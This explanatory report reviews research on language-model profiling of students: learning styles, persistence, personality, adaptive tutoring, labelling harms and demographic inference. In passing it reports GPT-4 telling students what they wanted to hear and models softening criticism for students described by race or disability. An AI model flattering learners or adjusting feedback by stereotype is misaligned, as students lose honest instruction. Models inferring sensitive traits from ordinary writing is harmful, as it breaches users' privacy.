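On the sensing-intuitive scale, where accuracy looks best, neither model reached the baseline.

Without examples, GPT-4o recognized 96 of the 114 sensing students but only 11 of the 39 intuitive ones. It labelled 18 sensing students as intuitive, so only 11 of the 29 students with that label (38%) were intuitive according to the questionnaire. GPT-4o labelled 28% of the intuitive students and 16% of the sensing ones as intuitive, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time.

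GPT-4o's labels were somewhat more informative on the other two scales. It labelled only 21 students as global learners, and 13 of those labels were correct (62%, while global learners made up 36% of the whole sample). It labelled 31 as active learners, and 23 of those labels were correct (74%, compared with 52% of the sample). Chance would rarely produce gaps this large, so the dialogues probably contained some usable evidence. But GPT-4o missed 42 of the 55 global learners and 57 of the 80 active ones.

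Gemini's errors on the active-reflective scale went in the opposite direction. It labelled 148 of the 153 students as active, while GPT-4o labelled 122 of them as reflective. The two models must therefore have given opposite labels to at least 117 students from the same text. A school that switched from GPT-4o to Gemini would have seen most of its students' labels change from reflective to active.

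The students were split almost equally on this scale, so an uneven sample can't explain this. A more likely reason is that the task gave students few ways to show the difference. The scale is partly about working in groups or alone, but everyone in the study was typing to a chatbot. With so little evidence, each model seems to have fallen back on its own default. For the other two scales, Zamanifard and colleagues suggest the defaults may come from training on tutorials and worked examples, which make concrete, step-by-step thinking look typical.

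### Why examples can make the bias worse

Adding examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the sensing-intuitive scale from 70% to 73%, but it no longer recognized any of the 39 intuitive students. It used the label "intuitive" only twice, and was wrong both times. On the active-reflective scale, the examples changed its default label from reflective to active. It labelled 98 students active, up from 31, so at least 67 students got a new label although their dialogues had not changed. Gemini changed less, and it recognized 12 of the 55 global learners, up from 6.

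A model can learn from examples both what each label looks like and how common it is. If the 60 examples matched the sample, about 45 of them were sensing learners. Even a model that can barely tell the dialogues apart can learn from this that "sensing" is the usual answer.

*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) named this effect majority label bias and demonstrated it in GPT-3, an early language model. The order of the examples also affected the answers. When every example but the last was positive, GPT-3 answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time. *BiasICL* (2025) isolated the effect of frequency in models that read medical images. The researchers kept the number of examples fixed and raised only the share that showed disease, and the models' rate of disease diagnoses rose almost in proportion.

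The problem persists in newer models. In an experiment in *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026), models saw examples of reasoning steps, most of them correct, and then judged whether other steps were correct. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, reached an accuracy of 85% but a balanced accuracy of only 69%. Across all models and tasks, prompting with examples gave an average balanced accuracy of 60%, while a separate predictor given the same examples reached 74%. The examples therefore contained information that prompting did not extract.

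Favouring the common label is sensible when the evidence about a student is weak, because it is then the most accurate guess, as the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule showed. But this doesn't justify GPT-4o's results on the sequential-global scale, where examples cut its accuracy from 67% to 57%. It would have scored 64% by calling everyone sequential, but it labelled 19 students as global, and 15 of them were sequential learners.

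A developer could put equal numbers of examples with each label in the prompt, then repeat the test with different examples in a different order. Zamanifard and colleagues drew the examples at random for each round of testing and acknowledge that repeated draws might give different results.

### How far the questionnaire is to blame

Some of the apparent errors may be faults in the reference labels. The questionnaire covers students' general habits, while the dialogue shows how they handled one problem. A student who usually prefers theory may still discuss a security breach in practical terms because the problem requires it.

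The labels also split a continuous score in two, which affects the rarer label most. Felder and Spurlin report that in three successive classes of electrical engineering students at Ryerson University, 34% to 37% of each class counted as intuitive learners, but only 11% to 15% had a moderate or strong intuitive preference. Roughly 60% or more of the intuitive students were thus close to the middle, whereas most of the sensing students had at least a moderate preference. If the Clemson sample was similar, many of the 39 students GPT-4o was supposed to identify differed little from their sensing classmates.

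Students' scores also change when they take the questionnaire again:

| Time between tests | Active-reflective | Sensing-intuitive | Sequential-global | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 46 |
| 7 months | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 24 |
| 8 months | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 124 |

The figures, which Felder and Spurlin collected from three studies, are correlations between the two sets of scores. Livesay and Dee (2005), in *Test-Retest Reliability of the Index of Learning Styles for First-Year Engineering Students*, found a similar correlation of 0.80 on the sensing-intuitive scale after five weeks, but only 0.60 on the sequential-global scale. On average, their students gave the same answer to more than 75% of the questions.

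These correlations make it possible to estimate how well a second sitting of the questionnaire would have done in the Clemson test. If scores follow a bell curve and 25.5% of students are intuitive learners, a correlation of 0.79 means that about two thirds of the intuitive students would get the same label four weeks later. The second sitting would have a balanced accuracy of about 78% when scored against the first, compared with 56% for GPT-4o. On the active-reflective scale, about 80% of students would keep their label, while the two models matched it for 53% to 58%.

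Because the labels are unstable, a profiler can't reasonably be expected to score 100%, but this accounts for only about half of the shortfall. We don't know how much of the rest is due to the models and how much to the dialogues. Zamanifard and colleagues did not train a simpler text classifier for comparison or ask human experts to guess the students' styles from the same chats. If experts also failed, the dialogues would be the problem, and a stronger model would not help.

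### Signs of persistence in mathematics chats

Another approach is to look for particular acts in a conversation. Ober, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Identify Indicators of Persistence from Students’ Dialogues*, did this with 107 middle-school English learners, who were 12 years old on average. The students solved ratio problems in conversation with three scripted characters, a teacher and two classmates. They wrote about 25 messages each, averaging seven words per message.

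Two experienced human coders marked signs of persistence in the conversations, such as trying again, asking for clarification or wanting to keep working. They also marked signs of interest, self-efficacy, prior knowledge and finding the task hard. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did the same from similar instructions, each at four levels of randomness.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

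κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders each marked a random 10% of messages as persistent, they would agree on 82% of them, mostly because both left them unmarked. Their kappa would be zero. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than chance.

| Signs of | Two human coders | Same model, run twice | Human and model |
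|---|---|---|---|
| Self-efficacy | 0.89 | 0.79 to 0.83 | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| Interest | 0.68 | 0.76 to 0.89 | −0.28 to 0.20 |
| Persistence | 0.51 | 0.70 to 0.82 | 0.04 to 0.43 |
| Finding the task hard | 0 | 0.83 to 0.89 | 0.00 to 0.01 |

The humans and models agreed about persistence on 78% to 92% of messages, but mostly on messages that showed no sign of it. Each model's answers were very consistent across runs, so a developer who ran one twice and got the same answer would have had false confidence in it.

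GPT-4o marked about 1,600 messages as showing that the task was hard. One human coder marked none and the other marked 14, because they counted only direct remarks about difficulty. GPT-4o also marked at least about 1,500 messages as showing prior knowledge, apparently because it treated correct answers as evidence. The human coders accepted only knowledge from outside the task and found none. A profiler that coded messages as GPT-4o did could easily write "finds ratios difficult" about a child who never said so.

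These results are hard to apply to children because, judging by the published averages, students wrote only about a quarter of the 10,919 messages and the scripted characters wrote the rest. The kappas may therefore mostly reflect how people and models read the script, and those for the students' own messages could be higher or lower.

Even people found persistence hard to identify, although the instructions tied it to visible behaviour, because marking a message as persistent still requires judging why the student wrote it. A child who is learning English and asks what a question means may be determined to solve it, or may just not know a word.

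### Struggle in a science game

Agreement was much higher for struggle in *Wake: Tales from the Aqualab*, a game about marine biology for students in grades 6 to 9. In *Integrating Large Language Models and Machine Learning to Detect Struggle*, Liu, Wei and colleagues converted the game's logs into plain-text lists of what each player did and when. Each list covered one task. Two graduate students marked a list as "struggle" if anything suggested the player was having difficulty or needed help.

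At first the two coders agreed poorly (κ = 0.45), partly because one knew the game better. They discussed their differences and settled on a joint answer for each list. Their agreement rose to 0.76 and 0.78 on later sets of lists, so the concept became reasonably clear after this discussion.

The researchers tried three prompts with GPT-4o and compared the results with XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning program that used 58 measurements from the logs:

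| Method | Agreement with human coders (κ) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, definition of struggle only | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o, with task goals, difficulty and expected steps | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o, with four explained examples | 0.70 |
| XGBoost | 0.72 |

The examples did no harm here, unlike those in the Clemson study. There were only four, and each came with an explanation that pointed to specific behaviour, such as pausing for a long time during an experiment or repeatedly returning to the same place. They therefore showed GPT-4o what to look for, not just which answer was common.

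GPT-4o's mistakes were also easy to trace. It labelled every attempt at one task as struggle because the game's main character has a scripted line expressing uncertainty. After the researchers told it to separate the story from the player's actions, its kappa rose slightly to 0.72, and was 0.71 on 100 new lists. GPT-4o also missed long pauses, probably because the lists gave the total time elapsed and it had to subtract to find the gaps. A developer could fix that by printing the length of each pause. It would be much harder to find the cause of a wrong "reflective" label.

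XGBoost was better at spotting pauses and at judging complex tasks, so Liu and colleagues combined the two programs with rules about which to trust. The combination reached a kappa of 0.92 on the 200 lists used to design it, but 0.77 on 100 new ones, compared with 0.69 for either program alone. The fall shows that the rules fitted the first set too closely. Even so, 0.77 is about the level of agreement between the two human coders.

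The coders and GPT-4o worked from the same record, which makes agreement easier than in the Clemson study, where the questionnaire drew on a student's whole experience of learning. Agreement also doesn't prove that the player felt stuck. Liu and colleagues point out that an outside observer can't be certain of this. A player who pauses for two minutes may have gone to get a drink.

### Personality from conversation

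Personality research provides more evidence about lasting traits, though nearly all of it comes from adults. Most of these studies use the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), an early study, found an average correlation of 0.29 between the traits that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred from Facebook posts and the users' own questionnaire scores.

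*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent result. Seven commercial models scored personality from spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. Their scores matched participants' own ratings about as closely as, or more closely than, ratings by people who know the person being rated usually do. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health, which is stronger evidence than agreement with a questionnaire alone. The study did not test whether the results differ by age, gender or race, according to a University of Michigan article, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*. The results are therefore an uncertain guide to how well models would judge a twelve-year-old.

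The interviews with 555 adults described earlier gave a much less favourable result. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, added the newer GPT-5 Mini to the comparison, but still no model's correlation with any questionnaire item or trait exceeded 0.27. Yet three of the models agreed fairly well with one another about the five traits, with coefficients between 0.54 and 0.76. They seem to have interpreted people's speech in a similar way that did not match how those people described themselves. A school that used three models to profile a pupil could therefore mistake their agreement for evidence that the profile was accurate. Wright and colleagues found that averaging several models gave the best match with self-ratings, but averaging can't remove an error that all the models make.

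How Zhu and colleagues prepared the text may partly explain the poor result. They removed punctuation and a standard list of common English words, including "not", so a sentence such as "I was not nervous" would reach the model as "nervous". The interviews were also about recent emotional and social experiences, which may show more about a person's state at the time than about what they are usually like.

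Asking questions designed to bring out a trait seems to help. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash hold 20 short conversations with each of 33 adults, four for each trait. To learn about conscientiousness, for example, it asked about something important the person had to get done that week and how it went. The correlations between the resulting scores and those from a 50-question personality test ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. With only 33 people, these figures are imprecise, and the true correlation for agreeableness could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.64.

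The participants rated both sets of results equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5. But the two sets agreed only moderately, so for many people at least one must have been wrong by a fair margin. A student's approval of a profile is therefore weak evidence that it is correct.

Training can also improve the scores. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compared several ways of scoring written answers to open questions. Agreement with people's self-ratings rose as researchers customized the model more closely to the task. Models given no examples or training, which is how most schools would use them, did worst.

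### Why an act is easier to describe than a trait

"Tried problem 4 again after two wrong answers" is a claim about one moment, and a teacher can check it against the log. "Is persistent" also covers many situations that the system never sees. Getting from the act to the trait adds another chance of error. Suppose a model identifies an act correctly 90% of the time, and the act points to the right one of two traits 70% of the time. The trait label is then correct with a probability of

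0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

The second part counts the cases where two errors cancel out. Even a model that never misread an act would only reach 70%.

The same behaviour can have several explanations. A child who asks for three hints may be persistent, unsure of the material or hoping to be given the answer. If a profile records the three requests, and not only the label "persistent", a teacher who knows the child can decide between these explanations.

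A model can describe an act only if the conversation contains it, so choosing a concrete word isn't enough. Zhu and colleagues argue that models predicted concrete behaviour better than abstract traits, and the questionnaire item "tends to be lazy" did have the highest correlation in their study. But the correlation for "is outgoing, sociable", which also describes behaviour, was negative for every model. People can talk about a recent experience without showing how sociable they usually are.

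A profiler that records a learner's actions can still support a cautious statement about a trait later, because an average over many sessions is much more reliable than a measurement from a single session, as the Spearman-Brown formula shows.

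## What happens when teaching follows the profile

A correct profile is only worth having if students learn more when teaching follows it, and a wrong one can set a student back. Suppose a profile is right with probability p. A student gains g when teaching follows a correct profile and loses l when it follows a wrong one. The average effect is then

p × g − (1 − p) × l

If the gain from a correct profile equals the loss from a wrong one, the profile has to be right more than half the time to help on average. If the loss is twice the gain, it has to be right more than two thirds of the time. GPT-4o's best balanced accuracy in the Clemson dialogues was 59%, which is between these two thresholds, so whether using its profiles would help depends on how large the loss is relative to the gain.

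### Matching teaching to learning style

For learning styles, g depends on the claim that students learn more when teaching matches their style. Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Styles*, call this the meshing hypothesis and set out what would prove it. Researchers must sort students by style, randomly assign the students in each group to one of two teaching methods, and give everyone the same test. The method that works best for one group must then differ from the method that works best for the other, a pattern called a crossover. These invented test scores show one:

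| | Examples first | Theory first |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing learners | 70 | 60 |
| Intuitive learners | 65 | 75 |

If the intuitive learners had scored 85 with examples first, there would be no crossover. Everyone would do best with examples first, and the school wouldn't need to know anybody's style.

Pashler and colleagues searched several thousand articles and found only one study that arguably showed the pattern. That study started with 324 gifted high-school students but sorted only 112 of them into groups with one outstanding ability, and the effect appeared after the researchers removed outliers for reasons they did not specify. Several better-designed experiments found no crossover. In one, 123 medical residents worked through modules that put the problem either before or after the information needed to solve it. Sensing learners were expected to do better with the problem first and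 intuitive learners with the information first, but they did not. The sensing-intuitive scale is close to one that both the Connecticut and the Clemson profilers tried to infer.

The reviewers accepted that people have fairly stable preferences. They objected to inferring a teaching method from those preferences, and added that many versions of the idea remained untested.

Later reviews mostly agree. Australian Catholic University's guide *Learning styles* gives most weight to a 2015 meta-analysis by Peterson and Meissel, which combined 15 studies and found negligible effects. Hattie and O'Leary reviewed 17 meta-analyses and found that matching teaching to learning styles had an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, according to their abstract, reposted in Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025). Correlational studies show a stronger average relationship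 (r = 0.24), but Hattie and O'Leary argue that these studies often confuse learning styles with learning strategies, such as how a student revises.

Some evidence supports matching teaching to learning style. Across 21 experiments with 1,712 participants, mostly on visual, auditory and verbal styles, students whose teaching matched their style did better by about 0.3 standard deviations on average. That would be a useful gain if matching caused it, but both style groups benefited on only 11 of the 42 outcome measures (26%). If matching did nothing and each group's result were a coin toss, both groups would appear to benefit 25% of the time. Most of the experiments also failed to meet common quality standards.

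One study shows how matching teaching to learning style can appear to help. College students who pictured a set of statements remembered more of them than students who thought about how the statements sounded, whatever their learning style. Because picturing was the better method for both groups, matching seemed to make a large difference, helping visual learners and harming auditory learners.

### The Clemson eye-tracking study

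Researchers at Clemson also tracked students' eyes while the students solved problems with the help of a language model. Each student saw some explanations that fitted their learning style and some that did not. With matched explanations, students' eyes made smaller jumps across the solution and different students' gaze moved in more similar ways, but they did not look at the solution for longer. A measure based on slow and fast changes in pupil size, which researchers use as a sign of mental effort, was higher for unmatched explanations.

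Matching therefore seems to have changed how students read, but the study did not establish that they learned more. The effects on gaze were clearest for sequential and visual learners. As in the Connecticut trial, one kind of text may simply suit most students. Here that would be the step-by-step text, which counts as matched for sequential learners.

Easier reading isn't always better for learning either. Rereading a chapter feels comfortable and takes less effort than answering practice questions, but the questions usually teach more, according to ACU's guide.

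An earlier study, *Quantifying learning-style adaptation in effectiveness of LLM teaching* (Weijers, de Castilho and colleagues, 2024), compared students who received standard material from GPT-4 with students who received material fitted to their learning style. The results were preliminary. GPT-4 could write in the different styles, but its answers varied and it tended to tell students what they wanted to hear.

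### Adapting to what a student knows

The evidence is much better for adapting teaching to what students already know. Pashler and colleagues call it undeniable that the best method can differ between students, and give prior knowledge as the main example. A student who can't yet add fractions gains little from a lesson on algebraic fractions, however it is presented.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Adaptive Learning Systems from 2010 to 2022*, combined 45 studies, nearly all from before language models reached classrooms. They found an average benefit of 0.70 standard deviations over non-adaptive teaching. A school should probably expect less, because the effect varied with the research design and where the study was published. The gain was more modest in six German schools, where 656 students in grades 7 to 12 did better on delayed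 tests, but not on immediate ones, when teachers used technology to adapt their lessons.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial with a language-model tutor, which took place during a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. The researchers randomly divided the students into two groups with the same lessons and chatbot. One half got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, a program chose each problem's difficulty from four levels.

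The program describes a student with three numbers: how well the student performs at the start of a topic, how well they could perform after solving every problem, and how fast they learn. It keeps many possible sets of these numbers and gives each set a probability. After each problem, a language model uses the student's code and chat to estimate how many serious attempts the student made and how good the conversation was. Sets that fit this evidence become more probable. The program then simulates many possible sequences of future problems, picks the one that leads to the best performance, and sets only its first problem. It repeats the process after the student tries that problem.

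Reading the code and chat matters because beginners rarely write a correct program on the first try. A knowledge-tracing model that used only right and wrong answers would count a typing error as a lack of knowledge and would never rate any student as having mastered a skill.

On a written exam without AI help, the students with adapted practice scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the other group. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 56th percentile. The researchers analysed 770 of the 1,047 students who took part, excluding those who dropped out, cheated or followed a different version of the programme. Drop-out rates did not differ significantly between the two groups.

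The result is good evidence that adapting practice to students' estimated knowledge can help teenagers. How much the language model contributed is less clear, because no group received practice adapted only to right and wrong answers. Chung and colleagues' analysis also suggests that the gain came through greater engagement, so problems at the right level may have helped mainly by keeping students working.

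Few other trials test a profile this directly. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies of language-model tutors published up to August 2026. Only 20 of the tutors explicitly estimated anything about the learner, and 14 of those used the estimate to decide what to do next. Nine studies combined both steps with an explicit teaching policy and a measured result. Adak and colleagues conclude that language-model tutors can improve learning, depending on how they teach and how much students engage, but this conclusion is about tutors in general, not profiles.

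Some of the remaining evidence is circular. *Teaching According to Students' Aptitude* (2025) reports learning gains from a mathematics tutor that draws on a student's persona, history and likely forgetting. As in the Connecticut rehearsal, the students were simulated by a language model. Here it was GPT-4o mini, given the same kind of persona and history that the tutor used.

Real students may also give a profiler very little data. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) summarizes a two-year randomized trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools. Nearly every student tried the tutor, but the median student sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised. For many of these children, a profile based on chats would draw on only a few messages.

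### Whether the lesson changes with the profile

A profile can help or harm a student only if the tutor acts on it. Hatchett, Basu Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Context Matters*, developed a test of whether a tutor does this, called the Personalization Policy Probe, and applied it to GPT-5.2. They created 50 imaginary calculus students from the published statistics of a motivation questionnaire, so that traits occurred together as often as they do in real students. One student, for example, loses interest in dull material, believes effort will pay off and feels uneasy in exams. GPT-5.2 chose the five most important of 22 teaching strategies, such as worked examples, goal setting or check-ins. It did this 100 times with the student's description and 100 times with only the lesson topic.

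The researchers compared the resulting plans with those of two calculus instructors, using

distance = ½ × Σ |share in plan A − share in plan B|

where each share is how often a strategy appears among all the choices, and the sum runs over the 22 strategies. Identical plans have a distance of 0, and plans with no strategy in common have a distance of 1.

For all 50 students, GPT-5.2's plans were closer to the instructors' plans when it had a description of the student, and for more than half, the gap shrank by at least 10%. The plans shifted from worked examples and guided practice towards strategies such as goal setting, but they were still much less focused on the student than the instructors' plans were.

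Part of that gap comes from the benchmark. On average, the two instructors agreed on only 2.1 of their five strategies, compared with 1.1 for random picks. They also chose strategies for one trait at a time, and the researchers added these choices together. A plan built this way will cover more strategies than one from a model limited to five for the whole student.

The second experiment is more worrying. Hatchett and colleagues wrote a student description with 15 traits from the questionnaire and eight irrelevant facts, such as having two siblings, then removed one item at a time to see how much the plan changed. The instructors separately rated how much each item should matter. Their ratings had almost no relationship to the size of the changes (rank correlation 0.11). Removing a liking for crossword puzzles or a preference for printed books noticeably changed the plan, while removing the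 student's critical thinking, which the instructors considered important, hardly did. Some of these shifts may be random variation between runs. If they are not, each extra detail in a profile can influence a lesson for no good reason.

Models also have trouble predicting from a description of a student which feedback that student will like. In *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to predict how 321 Japanese high-school students had rated AI-written feedback on their biology answers for qualities such as clarity. Even when the models had a student's personality scores and answers about biology and AI, many of the correlations between their predictions and the student's real ratings were only about 0.1. When the models also saw how the student had rated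 feedback on six other questions, every correlation rose, and the best reached 0.48.

### How a low estimate can confirm itself

A wrong profile does more harm the longer it lasts. In the loop described for GenMentor, a profile shapes the evidence for its next update, which can also keep a wrong estimate of knowledge in place. Suppose a program estimates a 20% chance that a child is ready for harder fractions, when the child is ready. It sets easy problems, which 95% of ready children and 90% of unready ones would solve. If the child gets ten in a row right, the estimate rises only to 30% by Bayes' rule. Solving two harder problems, which 80% of ready children and 30% of unready ones would solve, would have raised it to 64%.

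The child has made no mistakes, but the problems were too easy to show much of what the child can do. After a term of them, the child really will be behind classmates who practised harder ones, so a teacher who then checks the profile will find it accurate.

A wrong learning style in a profile also narrows the material a child sees. *Learning styles*, an Education Endowment Foundation guide for schools last reviewed in October 2025, gives no estimate of the benefit of learning styles because a systematic search found no studies that met its criteria. It warns that restricting pupils to activities that match their reported preferences may damage their progress, especially in primary school, where preferences are still very flexible. It also points out that visualization is particularly valuable in some areas of mathematics. A child whose profile records a dislike of diagrams may therefore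 see fewer of them in those areas.

### Labels and expectations

People also draw conclusions that a label does not support. Sun, Norton and Nancekivell (2023), in *Beware the myth*, told American children, parents and teachers about two pupils, one who learns best by seeing and one who learns best by using their hands. In the first of three experiments, 73 children aged 6 to 12 rated how smart each pupil was on a scale from 1 to 4. They gave the visual learner 2.88 on average and the hands-on learner 2.26. For 94 parents, the averages were 3.02 and 2.55. Parents also thought the hands-on learner was sportier, so they didn't rate the visual learner higher on everything.

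When another 172 parents and teachers had to say which pupil was smarter, they tended to choose the visual learner, and teachers did so more strongly than parents. In the third experiment, 200 parents and teachers predicted both pupils' report cards on a ten-step scale from below C− to A+:

| Subject | Visual learner | Hands-on learner |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.36 | 5.82 |
| Language arts | 7.15 | 5.67 |
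| Social studies | 6.96 | 5.55 |
| Science | 7.62 | 7.80 |
| Art | 8.61 | 9.09 |
| Gym | 7.07 | 9.01 |

In mathematics, one sentence about how the pupil learns made a difference roughly equal to the gap between a B and a B+. The small difference in science could be due to chance.

The pupils in these experiments were imaginary, and the participants knew almost nothing about them beyond the description. The experiments also didn't test whether teachers treat real children differently after reading such a description. But profilers do produce similar descriptions, such as the line about pictures and diagrams in one of the Connecticut profiles.

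Children may also apply a label to themselves. The Connecticut profiles addressed the student as "you". The Education Endowment Foundation warns that labelling pupils as particular kinds of learners is likely to weaken their belief that effort leads to success and to give them an excuse for failing. Sun and colleagues asked children only about other pupils, so their study can't confirm this. But a seven-year-old who already thinks hands-on learners are less smart could easily conclude, on being told they are one, that they are less smart themselves.

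*Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Jussim and Harber, 2005) reviewed 35 years of studies and concluded that teachers' false beliefs about pupils do affect the pupils' results, but usually only a little, with typical effect sizes of 0.1 to 0.2. Teachers' expectations predict results mostly because they are accurate. The effects of false beliefs seem to fade more often than they build up, though they may be considerably larger for pupils from stigmatized groups.

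The timing of a profile matters too. In 1984 Stephen Raudenbush combined 18 experiments in which researchers gave teachers false information about pupils' potential. The information had a clear effect when teachers had only just met the class and almost none when they already knew the pupils well. An automatic profile could do the most harm if it reached a teacher in the first week of school, and less in March, when the teacher would have six months of experience to weigh against it.

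### Risk scores in Wisconsin

Schools used automatic predictions long before language models. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System uses data such as test scores, attendance and disciplinary records to estimate whether a pupil will graduate from high school on time. Schools receive these estimates while pupils are in middle school, so that they can offer help early.

The news organization The Markup found in *False Alarm* (2023) that when the system predicted a pupil would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three quarters of the time. False alarms were more common for Black and Hispanic pupils than for white pupils. The system used data that included race and family income.

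A flagged pupil has a one-in-four chance of failing to graduate on time, compared with about one in ten for all pupils in Wisconsin. The flag can be useful or harmful, depending on what the school does with it. If it leads to an offer of extra tutoring, a false alarm does little harm and may even help the pupil. If it leads a teacher to expect less, three pupils who would have graduated on time are harmed for every one whom the system identifies correctly.

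*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined nearly ten years of data to see what the scores had achieved. The system ranked pupils well by their risk of dropping out. It may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the data were also consistent with no effect. The researchers also argue that the state could direct help just as efficiently by looking only at pupils' schools and districts, because dropout risk differs so much between them. If they are right, Wisconsin could have directed help without labelling individual pupils, which may stigmatise them.

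### The same essay from a different pupil

A description of a student can also bias a language model's feedback, as it might a prejudiced teacher's. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, gave four models the same 600 essays by eighth-graders and changed only what the prompt said about the writer, such as their gender, race, learning needs or motivation. The changes in feedback followed stereotypes. When the prompt described the writer by race, as an English learner or as having a disability, the models often gave more praise and less substantive criticism.

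Such feedback is pleasant to read, so pupils and parents are unlikely to complain about it. But a pupil whose argument lacks evidence needs to be told so, and a classmate who wrote the same essay but was described differently would have been told. Over a school year, the classmate gets much more instruction in writing.

In *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (2025), Weissburg, Anand and colleagues tested nine models on choosing and writing explanations at different levels of difficulty for different students. Descriptions of a student's income or disability had the largest effects, and descriptions of gender or race had the smallest. The models sometimes followed a stereotype and sometimes reversed it, so correcting for bias in one direction would not be enough.

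Newer models have replaced those used in both studies and may behave differently. A developer can easily check this by submitting the same work with different descriptions of the student and comparing the feedback. Judging the differences is harder, because some descriptions should change the feedback. An English learner, for example, may well benefit from simpler wording. The wording can change while the criticism stays the same, so a test would need to score the two separately.

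### Comparing profilers with teachers

Teachers profile pupils too, forming impressions within days and often on little evidence. Teachers were among the participants who judged the hands-on learner less smart. It makes little sense to reject an automatic profile for its errors if the teacher's own judgment contains more.

This is a fair reply, but nobody has yet shown that a profiler does better. The Clemson study compared its models with a questionnaire, not with teachers. In studies where people and models did judge the same records, researchers scored the models against the people's answers, so the models could not have come out ahead.

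A fair comparison would give the teacher and the profiler the same pupils and the same decision, such as which exercise to set next. Both should be free to use the information they would normally have, which for a teacher includes seeing the pupil's face and remembering last week's lessons. Researchers would then randomly assign classes to teaching based on the teacher's judgment, the profile, or both, and measure learning with a later test that neither had influenced. Another group should get good lessons that don't adapt to individuals, because teaching without a profile is the simplest alternative to using a poor one.

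According to *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, an August 2026 brief from Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, students who receive intensive human tutoring gain between three and more than 15 months of learning, and AI-led tutoring does not yet have comparable evidence. But few schools can give every child a human tutor, so it is often more realistic to compare AI tutoring with one teacher teaching thirty pupils.

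An average score would still miss two differences between teachers and profilers. Teachers make different mistakes, so a child whom one teacher underestimates may do well with the next, but a profiler used in a thousand schools tends to make the same mistake about the same kind of child in all of them. Teachers also revise their impressions when a quiet pupil gives a brilliant answer, whereas a stored profile changes only if the system records that answer and its update rule allows the correction. The trial should therefore run for at least a school year and count how many of their wrong judgments the teachers and the profiler had corrected by the end, and for which pupils.

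## Inferring age, background and health from ordinary use

In an invented example, a student starts a session with a tutoring program by typing "soz im late had to get my brother, can we do the yr 8 fractions". The tutor needs only the request for help with fractions, but the message also suggests that the writer is about 12 or 13, goes to school in a country where school levels are called years instead of grades, and helps look after a younger child.

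Word choice, spelling and topics all vary with a writer's age, gender, schooling and first language. Hours of use do too. Someone who is never online during lessons but sends a burst of messages at four o'clock is probably a pupil or a teacher. Language models learn such patterns as a by-product of training to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, because who is writing affects which word comes next. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026), a study of Reddit comments, notes that models may learn these correlations even if nobody designed them to predict personal traits.

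Several weak clues can together support a strong inference. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a post that complains about traffic near the "Industrial Area" roundabout, a mall that was crowded before the sunset prayer and the price of karak, a milky tea. The writer also remembers coming home from school in 2010 and watching the opening of the Asian Games. The place is probably Doha, and the paper puts the writer's age at 28 to 33. The age is less certain than that range suggests, because it fits someone who was a teenager in 2010, but the writer could have been seven then and would now be in their early twenties.

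### What writing gives away

*Language Models Model Us*, a study from the winter 2023–24 MATS research programme, tested GPT-3.5 on essays that users of the dating site OKCupid wrote in 2012. The model read about 300 words by each person and chose a label.

| | Majority-class baseline | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 86% |
| Ethnicity | 60% | 82% |
| College education | 56% | 79% |
| Age (up to 30, or over) | 53% | 66% |
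| Sexual orientation | 93% | 67% |

The last row shows that an inference can be both intrusive and wrong. About 93% of the writers belonged to the largest group, so most of GPT-3.5's mistakes must have come from mislabelling members of that group.

Dating essays make the task easier because they are partly about their writers. The researchers also tested essays that students had written on set topics. Accuracy on gender was still 80%, ten points lower than on the dating essays, so ordinary schoolwork contains some of the same information.

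In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues ran similar tests on Reddit posts and found that larger models consistently inferred more. Khan, He and colleagues repeated their method with GPT-4o in *GraphProfiler* (2026), giving the model a person's posts and asking for a profile. The model correctly inferred 88.7% of 700 attributes of invented users, including income, occupation and place of birth. On real Reddit histories, it got 94.8% of ages and sexes right for the 143 users that every method in the comparison could process. The scoring was lenient, since an age range counted as correct if it contained the true age.

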